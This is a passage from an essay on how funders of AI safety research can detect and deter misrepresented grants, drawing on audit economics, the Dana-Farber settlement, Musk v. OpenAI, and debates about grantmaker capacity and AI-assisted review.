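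Olken also tried to get more villagers to attend the meetings where officials explained their spending. Invitations raised attendance by about 40 per cent, but missing spending fell only slightly, and the fall could have been due to chance. Villagers monitored wages, which were paid to them, more closely, but not materials, which made up about three-quarters of the cost. AI safety researchers are in a similar position, because they would all benefit if a project without substance lost its funding, but whoever exposes it has to do the work and makes enemies.

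Missing money is much easier to prove than a misdescribed research aim. Olken had two measures of the same road and used test roads to estimate how large an innocent difference could be. A funder who suspects relabelling has to establish what the recipient was planning before applying. The recipient can reply that its plans changed, which is often true and isn't misconduct. The best evidence may be in old drafts and private messages, which a funder can rarely demand without going to court.

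### Grant agreements and tax rules

A grant agreement can give the funder some of this access in advance. It can require the recipient to keep records, show them to an auditor, and repay any money spent outside the agreed purpose. This works best for a grant with a narrow purpose, and hardly at all for general support.

A funder trying to recover money over a false statement in an application would usually have to show that it relied on the statement and that the recipient knew it was untrue or didn't care whether it was true. A court could decide whether a team really ran the 200 experiments it reported. It would have much more trouble with a prediction that a method will help control superintelligent AI, because that is an opinion about the future.

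Suing a grantee is rarely worthwhile. The Long-Term Future Fund's average grant was about $43,000, and a contested lawsuit could easily cost more than that. Withholding the next instalment is faster and doesn't require a judge, which is another reason to pay grants in stages.

American tax law requires private foundations to supervise some grants, mostly those to organisations that are not public charities, such as companies and other private foundations. Under this rule, called expenditure responsibility, the foundation must investigate the recipient beforehand, sign an agreement that limits how the recipient can use the money, collect regular reports and give details to the tax authorities. If the recipient diverts money, the foundation must take reasonable steps to recover it and withhold further payments until it has assurances that it won't happen again. A foundation that neglects these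 duties can owe a tax of 20 per cent of the grant.

The expenditure responsibility rule usually doesn't apply to grants to American universities or to nonprofits that are public charities, which leaves out much AI safety research. Grants to individuals have separate rules. Even where the rule applies, it concerns whether the recipient spent the money on the stated charitable purpose, so a start-up that relabelled its research could file accurate reports every year.

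### The Dana-Farber settlement

Federal grants carry a much stronger threat. Under the False Claims Act, the US government can recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for its money. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A private person can also sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

In December 2025, the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston agreed to pay $15 million to settle such a case about research grants from the National Institutes of Health. According to the Department of Justice's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute Agrees to Pay $15M to Settle Fraud Allegations*, the institute admitted that its researchers had used six grants for work that led to 14 papers containing misrepresented or duplicated images and data. Some papers used the same image to represent different experimental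 conditions or different mice. The institute also admitted that a supervising researcher had failed to oversee the work properly.

Another researcher won four grants with applications that discussed the researcher's own article but didn't disclose that some of its images and data were misrepresented or duplicated. A safety researcher would be doing something similar by citing a successful test and leaving out a known problem with it. The institute settled, so no court ruled on whether it had broken the law.

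Sholto David, who searches published papers for suspicious images, brought the case. He had described many of the problems in a blog post in January 2024 and filed his claim that April. Retraction Watch's *Dana-Farber settles suit alleging image manipulation for $15 million* (2025) reports that he will receive 17.5 per cent of the settlement, or about $2.63 million. One of his lawyers said that most of the evidence had long been public, but someone had to connect the papers with the grants. The case took 20 months, while most take at least three years.

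Rewards can be larger still. When Duke University settled a research misconduct case for $112.5 million, a former laboratory technician received $33.8 million of it. A reward that large could make up for a lost career, which a funder's confidential contact for tips can't do.

More than $8.5 million of Dana-Farber's $15 million payment was restitution to the government. If the restitution is a fair measure of what the institute gained, payments of this size would deter false claims only if the chance of detection were above 8.5 ÷ 15, or about 57 per cent. Paying back the full three times that gain would have lowered the threshold to 33 per cent. The calculation leaves out legal fees and the embarrassment of corrections and retractions, which may well have hurt the institute more than the payment did. Dana-Farber also got credit for cooperating, including for disclosing further allegations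 that the government hadn't asked about. The institute paid the settlement, so the sum is a poor guide to what the researchers lost.

The False Claims Act could deter invented results in federally funded AI safety research, but it doesn't cover grants from private foundations or the British government. It would also be hard to use against relabelling, because showing that a researcher's stated reason for a project differs from her real one takes evidence that she may never have written down. Duplicated images are easier to detect, since anyone with enough patience can compare two published images.

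### Musk v. OpenAI

The best-known lawsuit by a donor to an AI organisation, Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, ended without a ruling on whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, although some reports put the figure at $44 million or more. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes messages from 2015 in which Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, asked him for $30 million over five years. Musk replied that governance was critical and he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later, Altman wrote that he planned a pure nonprofit focused on developing AI safely and distributing it widely.

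They never put this in a written contract. When Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked why someone would give so much money without one, Musk's lawyer replied that the two men had been very close and had trusted each other (Fortune, 2025).

By 2017, OpenAI's founders were arguing over how to raise billions of dollars and whether Musk would control any for-profit company they created. He left the board in 2018. OpenAI set up its for-profit arm the following year, and Microsoft eventually invested $13 billion. Musk sued in 2024, after founding a competitor, xAI. He accused Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, of breach of charitable trust (misusing property held for a charitable purpose) and of unjustly enriching themselves. He wanted the court to remove Altman, undo OpenAI's restructuring and direct as much as $134 billion to its nonprofit.

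OpenAI denied ever promising to remain a nonprofit for good. Its lawyers said that Musk had wanted a for-profit company under his own control and was now trying to hurt a competitor. They also argued that his donations were not specific enough to create a charitable trust. The judge called that question a "toss-up" when she refused to block the restructuring in March 2025, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025). In January 2026 she let the charitable trust, unjust enrichment and fraud claims go forward, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026). The jury later had to consider only the first two.

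The trial began in April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyer had obtained Brockman's private journal and asked him about an entry in which he called it "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit without Musk. A journal can be strong evidence of what a recipient was thinking, but few donors will spend enough on a lawsuit to obtain one.

On 18 May, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that he had three years to bring the charitable trust claim. He said he hadn't known of a breach until Microsoft's $10 billion investment, which he learned about in late 2022. OpenAI pointed out that it had created the for-profit arm publicly in 2019. The verdict was only advisory, but AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with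 Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims.

So nobody decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The jury also left open whether a donor can bring such a case at all. State attorneys general normally enforce charitable trusts, and California's had declined to join Musk, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. The judge also kept most of the argument about AI safety out of the trial. A court deciding whether a grant recipient had exaggerated its safety relevance could hardly exclude that argument.

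Musk said he would appeal, but other parts of the case were unfinished, so he first needed a separate final judgment on the charity claims, which he asked the judge to enter on 19 May. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account written after 10 August 2026, reports that she hadn't yet done so and that Musk hadn't filed a notice of appeal. His competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending, and the judge had appointed a mediator in July, as NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reports. An appeal over the charity claims would probably be difficult. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, notes that the time limit depended on a question of fact, and the judge thought there was substantial evidence for the jury's answer.

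The judge let Musk's case go to trial because his claims would have been in time if his account of when he found out about the conduct he was suing over was true, but the jurors didn't believe it. His complaint that she had given people a licence to loot charities if they could keep it quiet for a few years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) is therefore too strong. Still, a time limit on claims is awkward for funders of research that may take a decade to prove useful. A funder should put its conditions in writing and act on a suspicion when it arises, without waiting to see how the research turns out.

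### When penalties do harm

Every penalty will sometimes fall on an honest recipient. Suppose a funder could collect the $4.5 million needed to deter false claims at a 10 per cent chance of detection, and it wrongly punished 1 per cent of honest recipients. Each would lose $5 million, including the original $500,000 award. An honest applicant would therefore lose $50,000 on average, a tenth of the award, and would face a small risk of ruin. Many good researchers would apply elsewhere. In a later lecture, Becker said that the state should also consider the likelihood of punishing innocent people when it sets penalties.

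Reviewers are especially likely to mistake an honest claim for a misrepresentation when a project fails or its approach is unpopular. Those who always thought a theory was implausible may readily believe that its supporters were never sincere. If researchers expect this, they will propose projects that are more likely to succeed and promise only what they have nearly finished. Their applications would be more accurate, but the funder would lose the risky projects from which it expects most of its successes.

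Harsh penalties can also make researchers hide their mistakes. Suppose a researcher discovers an error in the results that won her last grant. If someone else exposes it, she will lose future grants worth $1.5 million, but she thinks the chance of that is only 10 per cent. Hiding the error therefore costs her $150,000 on average. If admitting it would cost her more than that, she has a financial reason to say nothing. A funder that wants to hear about errors should make a prompt correction cost almost nothing and reserve severe penalties for concealment. The Justice Department did this to a small extent when it gave Dana-Farber credit for disclosing more allegations.

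Most problems should first be handled with a correction. The recipient tells the funder what was wrong, the funder reconsiders any payments it hasn't made, and other researchers learn not to rely on the result. This is a fair response to carelessness or self-deception. But it does little to deter deliberate misrepresentation, because someone caught making a false claim loses little if they only have to correct it.

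Non-renewal is a much stronger deterrent, and the funder can use it without proving dishonesty, which also makes it easy to misuse. Funders decline to renew grants for many reasons, such as a change of priorities. If they don't give the reason, a careless recipient won't learn from the decision, and an honest one may come under suspicion. Before deciding, the funder should tell the recipient the reason and let it respond. It should also be willing to renew a grant for a well-run project that failed and reported the failure plainly.

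Funders could also publish short retrospectives on their grants, saying what each recipient promised, what it did and what the funder now thinks of the result. Funders who don't normally talk to one another could then check a recipient's record, so it couldn't escape a bad one by finding a new donor. The Indonesian auditors similarly read their findings to the village, where officials had reason to fear their neighbours' disapproval more than prosecution. To avoid turning publication into an accusation, a funder should cover all its grants above a certain size, or a random sample of them, and print the recipient's reply. It should also report its own mistakes, since a funder that ignored an obvious warning deserves some of the blame.

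## What checking costs and when it is worth it

Besides paying the auditor's fee, a funder spends hours arranging a check and reading the results. Recipients spend hours finding files and answering questions when they could be doing research. Checks also delay the start of sound projects. Without the funder knowing, some good researchers never apply because they have heard how much work it demands.

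Applicants' time adds up quickly when many people compete for a few awards. The European Research Council received 7,710 applications in a call for Starting Grants that closed in October, and expects to fund about 373, according to ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies*. If each application takes 100 hours (an invented figure), researchers spend about 2,070 hours applying per grant awarded, more than a year's work for one person. Ten more hours of paperwork per application would add about 200 hours per grant, but only ten if the funder asked just the winners for it.

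### Checking only some reports

Economists usually call the problem of keeping someone honest when checking is expensive "costly state verification", after Townsend's (1979) *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*. The "state" is a fact that one side knows, such as a firm's profit, and that the other can learn only through a costly audit. In Townsend's main model, a firm and an investor agree in advance what the firm will pay and when the investor will audit it. All payments made without an audit must be equal, because otherwise the firm would always report the profit that led to the smallest one. The best contract then looks like an ordinary loan. The firm pays a fixed sum, and the investor inspects its books only if it says it can't pay.

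Suppose a firm earns either $100,000 or $40,000 a year, and owes an investor $60,000 after a good year and $20,000 after a bad one. After a good year, an honest firm keeps $40,000. A firm that falsely reports a bad year keeps $80,000 if the investor doesn't check and nothing if the investor does. The investor can remove the incentive to lie by auditing a random half of the reports of a bad year, rather than all of them. The firm would then expect 0.5 × $80,000 = $40,000 from lying, which is no more than it keeps by telling the truth.

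Later economists developed the theory of random audits, but Townsend had already shown in the same paper that they can work better than audits that are certain to happen. He accepted that this weakened his explanation of why loans are so common.

Border and Sobel (1987) found in *Samurai Accountant* that the cheapest schemes also reward people whom an audit shows to be honest. In the example, the investor could collect $33,333 after each reported bad year and refund it in full if an audit confirms the report. If the investor audits 40 per cent of these reports, an honest firm still pays $20,000 on average after a bad year, and a lying firm expects to keep 0.6 × $66,667 = $40,000. The refund reduces the share of reports the investor has to audit from 50 to 40 per cent. A safety funder could similarly pay audited recipients for their time and add a bonus if their records match what they reported.

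These schemes work only if people believe the audits will happen. Border and Sobel point out that once everyone is reporting honestly, the principal knows what an audit will find and would rather save the money. A funder should therefore set aside the audit budget in advance and let someone outside its grantmaking team choose at random whom to audit. Audits also can't be too rare if the funder's worst penalty is to stop paying, because it can't make up for a low chance of detection with a larger penalty.

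### When an audit pays for itself

Suppose an audit of a $500,000 grant costs $15,000. If the project is misrepresented, the audit has a 60 per cent chance of revealing it, and the funder can then save half the money by stopping later payments. Auditing a misrepresented grant therefore saves 0.60 × $250,000 = $150,000 on average. If m is the share of grants that are misrepresented, the audit pays for itself when

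m × $150,000 > $15,000,

or when m is above 10 per cent. If 5 per cent of grants are misrepresented, the funder loses $7,500 per audit on average. If 20 per cent are, it gains $15,000.

Deterrence lowers the threshold. If the prospect of an audit persuades a fifth of the people who would have misrepresented their projects to propose sound ones, the funder gets full value for its $500,000 in each of those cases. But audits also take recipients' time, say 60 hours at $100 an hour. And if false alarms lead the funder to stop 2 per cent of honest projects halfway, each stoppage wastes $250,000 of good research. The table adds these effects one after another.

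| What the calculation includes | Share of misrepresented grants at which audits break even |
|---|---|
| The auditor's fee and the money saved | 10% |
| Also deterrence | 6.8% |
| Also recipients' time | 9.5% |
| Also false alarms | 11.6% |

With all these effects included, auditing a random fifth of the grants costs about a fifth as much as auditing all of them. It would probably deter fewer people, but even if it deters only half as many, the threshold falls to about 6.7 per cent. The chance of detection would then be 12 per cent, just enough to deter a group that has a 90 per cent chance of each renewal and would lose every renewal if caught.

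The size of the grant matters even more. Auditing a misrepresented project with a $43,000 grant, the Long-Term Future Fund's average, would save only $12,900. A $15,000 audit would lose money even if every grant of that size were misrepresented, unless it deterred other people from misrepresenting their work. For $5 million grants, a more thorough audit costing $60,000 would break even if 4 per cent were misrepresented.

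Nobody knows whether the share of misrepresented grants exceeds these thresholds, so a funder's first few audits may be worth their cost for the information alone.

### The price of a grantmaker's hour

So far the calculation has left out grantmakers' time, which may be the largest cost. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026) estimates that there are 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent AI safety grantmakers worldwide, or 70 to 90 including programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs. Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving when he made the estimate in March 2026, says it took him 20 minutes and that he has low confidence in it.

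In May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser, who manages some of Coefficient's grantmakers, appealed for more applicants in a forum post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026). He wrote that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Over a year of 1,800 working hours, $30 million comes to about $16,700 an hour. A 40-hour check would therefore delay about $670,000 of other grants, more than the $500,000 grant in the example.

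This figure depends heavily on the assumptions. Hazell guesses that he spent a third of his time on things other than grants, such as advising recipients and hiring. If a new grantmaker did the same, 40 hours of grant work would correspond to about $1 million. A commenter on Hazell's post put the average for all grantmakers at about $10 million a year. At that rate, the figure would be about $220,000.

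Delayed money can still pay for research later. Muehlhauser says that without another grantmaker, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. It can earn interest there, so the delay loses only the difference between the good the money would do now and the good it will do later. A funder could even gain by waiting if it learns which approaches work or if AI makes research cheaper.

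Delay does more harm if AI advances quickly. Muehlhauser writes that many employees of leading AI companies increasingly expect full automation of AI research and development within a year or two. A new safeguard does little good if it arrives after developers have released the system that needed it. If there is a 20 per cent chance each year that the research will come too late to matter, a year's delay costs about a fifth of the money's value, or $134,000 of the $670,000 held up by a 40-hour check.

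The next table adds this cost to the $15,000 fee, again for a $500,000 grant and a delay of one year. It leaves out deterrence, false alarms and recipients' time.

| Grantmaker's time per audit | Break-even share if money loses 5% of its value in a year | Break-even share if it loses 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 32% | 99% |
| 4 hours | 12% | 19% |

If grantmakers are as scarce as Muehlhauser says and the danger is close, a funder should almost never have them spend a week auditing a grant of this size. This is another reason to give the work to outside accountants and engineers, and have a grantmaker read only their conclusions.

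### Are grantmakers really scarce?

Several people doubted Muehlhauser's account. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, asked how that fund could manage with temporary staff who investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. He argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and that if the work is too hard to do that way, the fund may be doing harm and should stop. He also named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million.

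Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation may lack money for several reasons. It may want funders other than Coefficient, or its next project may be worthwhile but fall below the foundation's standard. Coefficient may have funded it recently and lack the time to look again, or may not have reached it in the queue. He also said that Coefficient had already funded many of the fund's recipients. He had information that made him doubtful about some of the others, and he wondered whether people with more time would have made the same grants.

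If many of the fund's recipients have already been through Coefficient's checks, the fund's quick method works partly because Coefficient has done the slower work. A new donor who used the same method in a part of the field that nobody had examined would be taking a larger risk. Another commenter suggested that Coefficient tell the fund why it had passed over particular applicants. This would let both funders use the same investigation with almost no extra work, although applicants might be less frank if they expected Coefficient to pass on what they said.

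Muehlhauser's reply also changes how to interpret the shortage, because he expected his team to spend most of its new staff time on planning and "active grantmaking", in which a grantmaker identifies a missing project and looks for someone to start it. Active grantmaking takes much longer than responding to applications, which, as far as he knows, is nearly all the Survival and Flourishing Fund does.

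Another participant, Buhl, asked why Coefficient didn't lower its standard of rigour. Hazell answered in June that AI safety grantmakers were already demanding less rigorous investigations than a year earlier, but stressed that this was his subjective impression.

Marcus Abramovitch doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers. He estimated that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety and 50 on making grants, or 28 workers per grantmaker. If an average organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker would be responsible for about three organisations, and he thought most could handle more. Many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and don't need grants. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the better comparison was with people who could work on safety if someone funded them. Abramovitch objected that this definition makes the number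 of potential workers almost unlimited.

In July, Aaron Scher argued that a field with plenty of money but few strong applicants needs more grantmakers only if active grantmaking works, and he had seen no evidence that would justify confidence that it does. Hazell offers some evidence that grantmakers are short of staff to evaluate the proposals they already receive. At Coefficient, he regularly saw proposals that might have met the standard but were rejected or left waiting because nobody had time to evaluate them properly.

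According to a rejection email posted in the discussion, more than 1,500 people had applied for Coefficient's grantmaking and related generalist jobs. Muehlhauser said the foundation would not hire below its standard, partly because managers' time was scarce too. If the foundation could train some of those applicants to check facts, at perhaps $100 an hour, a 40-hour check would cost $4,000. Checking is a narrower job than deciding which projects the field needs, so the shortage of good grantmakers doesn't mean there is a shortage of people who could audit grants.

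### The case for checking lightly

If a few grants produce most of the value, losing one of them can reduce the total benefit more than funding several worthless projects. Suppose a funder makes 100 equal grants, of which five produce 80 per cent of the total benefit and ten are misrepresented and produce nothing. If strict checks stop all ten and the funder spends the money on other sound projects, the total benefit rises by about 11 per cent. But if the same checks deter one of the best five applicants, the total falls by 16 per cent.

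The training programme MATS shows how unpromising a valuable project can look at first. When Coefficient made its first grant of $250,000 in 2019, some students were running the programme as a side project. The first group had five fellows, and there were no permanent full-time staff. MATS now trains about 100 people at a time, several times a year. Its founders had little for an auditor to inspect in 2019, and a funder that insisted on a record would probably have turned them away. (One success can't show how many similar side projects came to nothing.)

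Checks also cost the most, relative to grant size, for small grants like this one. Jay K, another commenter on Muehlhauser's post, pointed out that a funder's legal risks and running costs rise with the number of grants, whatever their size. A funder that added a fixed amount of checking to each grant would have a reason to make fewer, larger grants, which would favour organisations that are already well known.

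Trust can also attract good people. Researchers who could work elsewhere may prefer a funder that lets them get on with their work, and someone who took a pay cut to work on safety may resent having to prove her honesty every month. Hazell says he had to be wary of people trying to fool him, but this was much less of a problem than he had expected. The vast majority of people he dealt with seemed relatively honest and well-intentioned, though he met some "grifters". He was a grantmaker for two and a half years, so this is useful evidence, but he wouldn't have noticed anyone who fooled him successfully.

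Paperwork also favours researchers who are good at it or whose subject makes it easy. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, imagine two researchers who study AI-driven news systems. One wants to study how well these systems serve a language with few speakers, for which there is no established dataset or agreed measure of success. The other studies a popular English-language system and already has preliminary results. A panel could reasonably judge the English project more feasible, but if panels keep deciding this way, the lack of earlier work on the smaller language will keep it poorly studied. A safety researcher with a new idea about superintelligent AI is in a similar position when she competes with someone who already has a benchmark and results.

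### The case for checking more

Light checking works best when funders know the people they fund, but budgets are growing faster than grantmakers can get to know applicants. According to Hazell, the number of programme staff working on catastrophic risks at Coefficient doubled between 2019 and 2022, then grew by another factor of 2 to 2.5 by the end of 2025. Coefficient's spending on AI safety roughly doubled in 2025 alone. Hazell worries that the money available seems to be growing quite a bit faster than the number of grantmakers.

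The honesty of the people Coefficient funded in 2023 is weaker evidence about those who will apply for much larger sums in 2027, because more money makes relabelling more profitable and attracts people who have no friends in the field to disappoint. If grantmakers are also investigating less rigorously, as Hazell believes, they are relying more on trust when they have less reason to trust applicants.

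The break-even calculation treated a misrepresented grant only as wasted money, but a project with concealed capability spillovers can also raise the risk that the funder wanted to lower. Suppose such a project sets safety back by as much as $500,000 of good research would advance it, and stopping it halfway prevents half of the damage. An audit that catches it at that point saves $500,000 in money and avoided harm combined. If all misrepresented projects were like this, the break-even threshold would fall from 10 to 5 per cent. This supports audits that test for effects on general ability, which an accountant looking at invoices wouldn't find.

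Heavier checking protects a funder from false information but does much less to protect it from its own strategic mistakes. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post cited Coefficient's 2017 grant to OpenAI as a reason for care because it looks "fairly terrible" in hindsight. The foundation knew OpenAI's leaders well and said openly that most of the work was not safety research, so it would have learned little from an audit.

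### Choosing whom to check

A funder doesn't have to check every applicant equally. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies how to allocate something when every applicant wants it, checks are costly, and the allocator can't use payments or fines. One of its examples is a funding agency choosing which of several researchers should get a grant.

The best rule is for the funder to pick a favoured applicant and a threshold, then subtract the cost of checking each applicant's claim from the value claimed. If no other applicant's result exceeds the threshold, the favoured applicant gets the grant without a check. Otherwise, the funder checks the applicant with the highest result and awards them the grant if the claim holds up.

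For example, a funder might give the money to an established group without a check unless a newcomer's claimed safety benefit, minus the cost of checking it, exceeds $900,000. If two newcomers claim benefits of $700,000 and $800,000, the established group gets the money. If one of them instead claims $1 million and a check costs $15,000, the claim is worth $985,000 after the check, so the funder checks the highest claim, which could be the established group's. Nobody gains by exaggerating, because a newcomer has to pass a check to win and the established group's own claim doesn't affect whether it gets the money without one.

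Ben-Porath and colleagues show that an applicant is more likely to be the right one to favour if the funder expects more from it, is less uncertain about it, or would have to spend more to check it. Favouring applicants that cost more to check could be dangerous in practice, because the model takes that cost as given, while a dishonest group could make its records hard to inspect. A safety funder should make allowances for work that is naturally hard to check, such as theory, but not for missing files. The model also assumes that a check always reveals the truth, but no check of whether research is relevant to safety does that.

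*Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies a principal who divides a budget among many people but can audit only some of them. The best scheme combines targeted random audits with changes to how much people receive. For instance, a safety funder with time for ten audits a year could draw them at random from its largest grants and give applicants who ask for unusually large sums slightly less than they requested. This would reduce the reward for exaggerating without adding paperwork to small grants.

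### Applications written by AI

Quickly produced AI-written applications also use up reviewers' time. In response, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has limited each lead researcher to six applications per year since September 2025. It also refuses applications that AI has substantially written (NIH, *Apply Responsibly*, 2025). Few researchers had been averaging more than six a year, but NIH had evidence that AI tools had enabled some to submit more than 40.

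The limit saves reviewers time and barely affects most applicants. It does little against misrepresentation, because someone with one relabelled project needs only one application. It might make people choose their best ideas, but a researcher could still use all six applications for versions of the same weak project. A small safety funder could easily copy the limit, but applicants could still send the same text to every other funder.

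The ban on AI-written applications is harder to enforce. The University of California, San Francisco, requires its researchers to certify that AI did not substantially develop their applications, according to its *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. An honest researcher who used AI heavily to improve her English may hesitate to sign, but a dishonest one will sign anyway. A safety funder should ask whether the applicant can explain and defend the text, and has little reason to care who wrote it.

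AI is probably not the only reason for the extra applications. The European Research Council received 7,710 applications, 60 per cent more than the year before, but it had also opened the competition to people who had just finished their doctorates and to those up to ten years past them. Mari Moora, a former panel member, told ERR News that average quality had not risen and that AI was a major cause of the increase. She judged many of the applications to be AI-written because they were dull, poor and unoriginal. This is weak evidence, since people also write badly and a reviewer may not notice AI's better work.

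### Reviews written by AI

Funders hope AI will also make reviewing cheaper. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, had six freely available models score 2,267 recent applications to two British research councils. The best model read each application ten times with different instructions, and its average scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average. Its correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, not far below the 0.24 between reviewers. It did much worse at predicting the final panels. Its correlation with individual panel members was 0.14, compared with 0.38 between members.

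The model was therefore almost as good as one more reviewer at the first stage, partly because reviewers agree so little. Yusuf suggests using such models to replace one reviewer or find the weakest proposals, but not to replace the panel. The models were small and far behind the best available in 2026, so stronger models might do better. But the study measured agreement with reviewers, who may have believed a misleading application, so it didn't test whether AI can detect misrepresentation.

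One attempt to save time with AI created more work. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reports that CRANE, a network supported by the public funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), used AI to reject half of the proposals in a cybersecurity competition before anyone had read them. After academics protested, the network promised to look at all the applications again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026). The network probably also lost some of its applicants' trust, though the protests don't show that the AI chose badly.

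A funder could get most of the time savings from AI without letting it make the final decision. Suppose a funder receives 1,000 applications and normally spends two hours on each. If AI picks out the weakest 500 and a person spends ten minutes checking each of those for mistakes, the funder still saves about 917 hours. It should also fully review a random sample of the 500 to estimate how many good projects the AI would have rejected. UKRI plans a safer test, in which AI will assess old applications and researchers will compare the results with the decisions people made.

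UKRI also plans to use in-person checks such as interviews for riskier awards. Interviews would suit a safety funder because an applicant who let AI write the proposal would have to say which experiments failed and what the group would do without the money. On Muehlhauser's figures, half an hour of a grantmaker's time delays about $8,300 of other grants, which is small compared with an award of $500,000.
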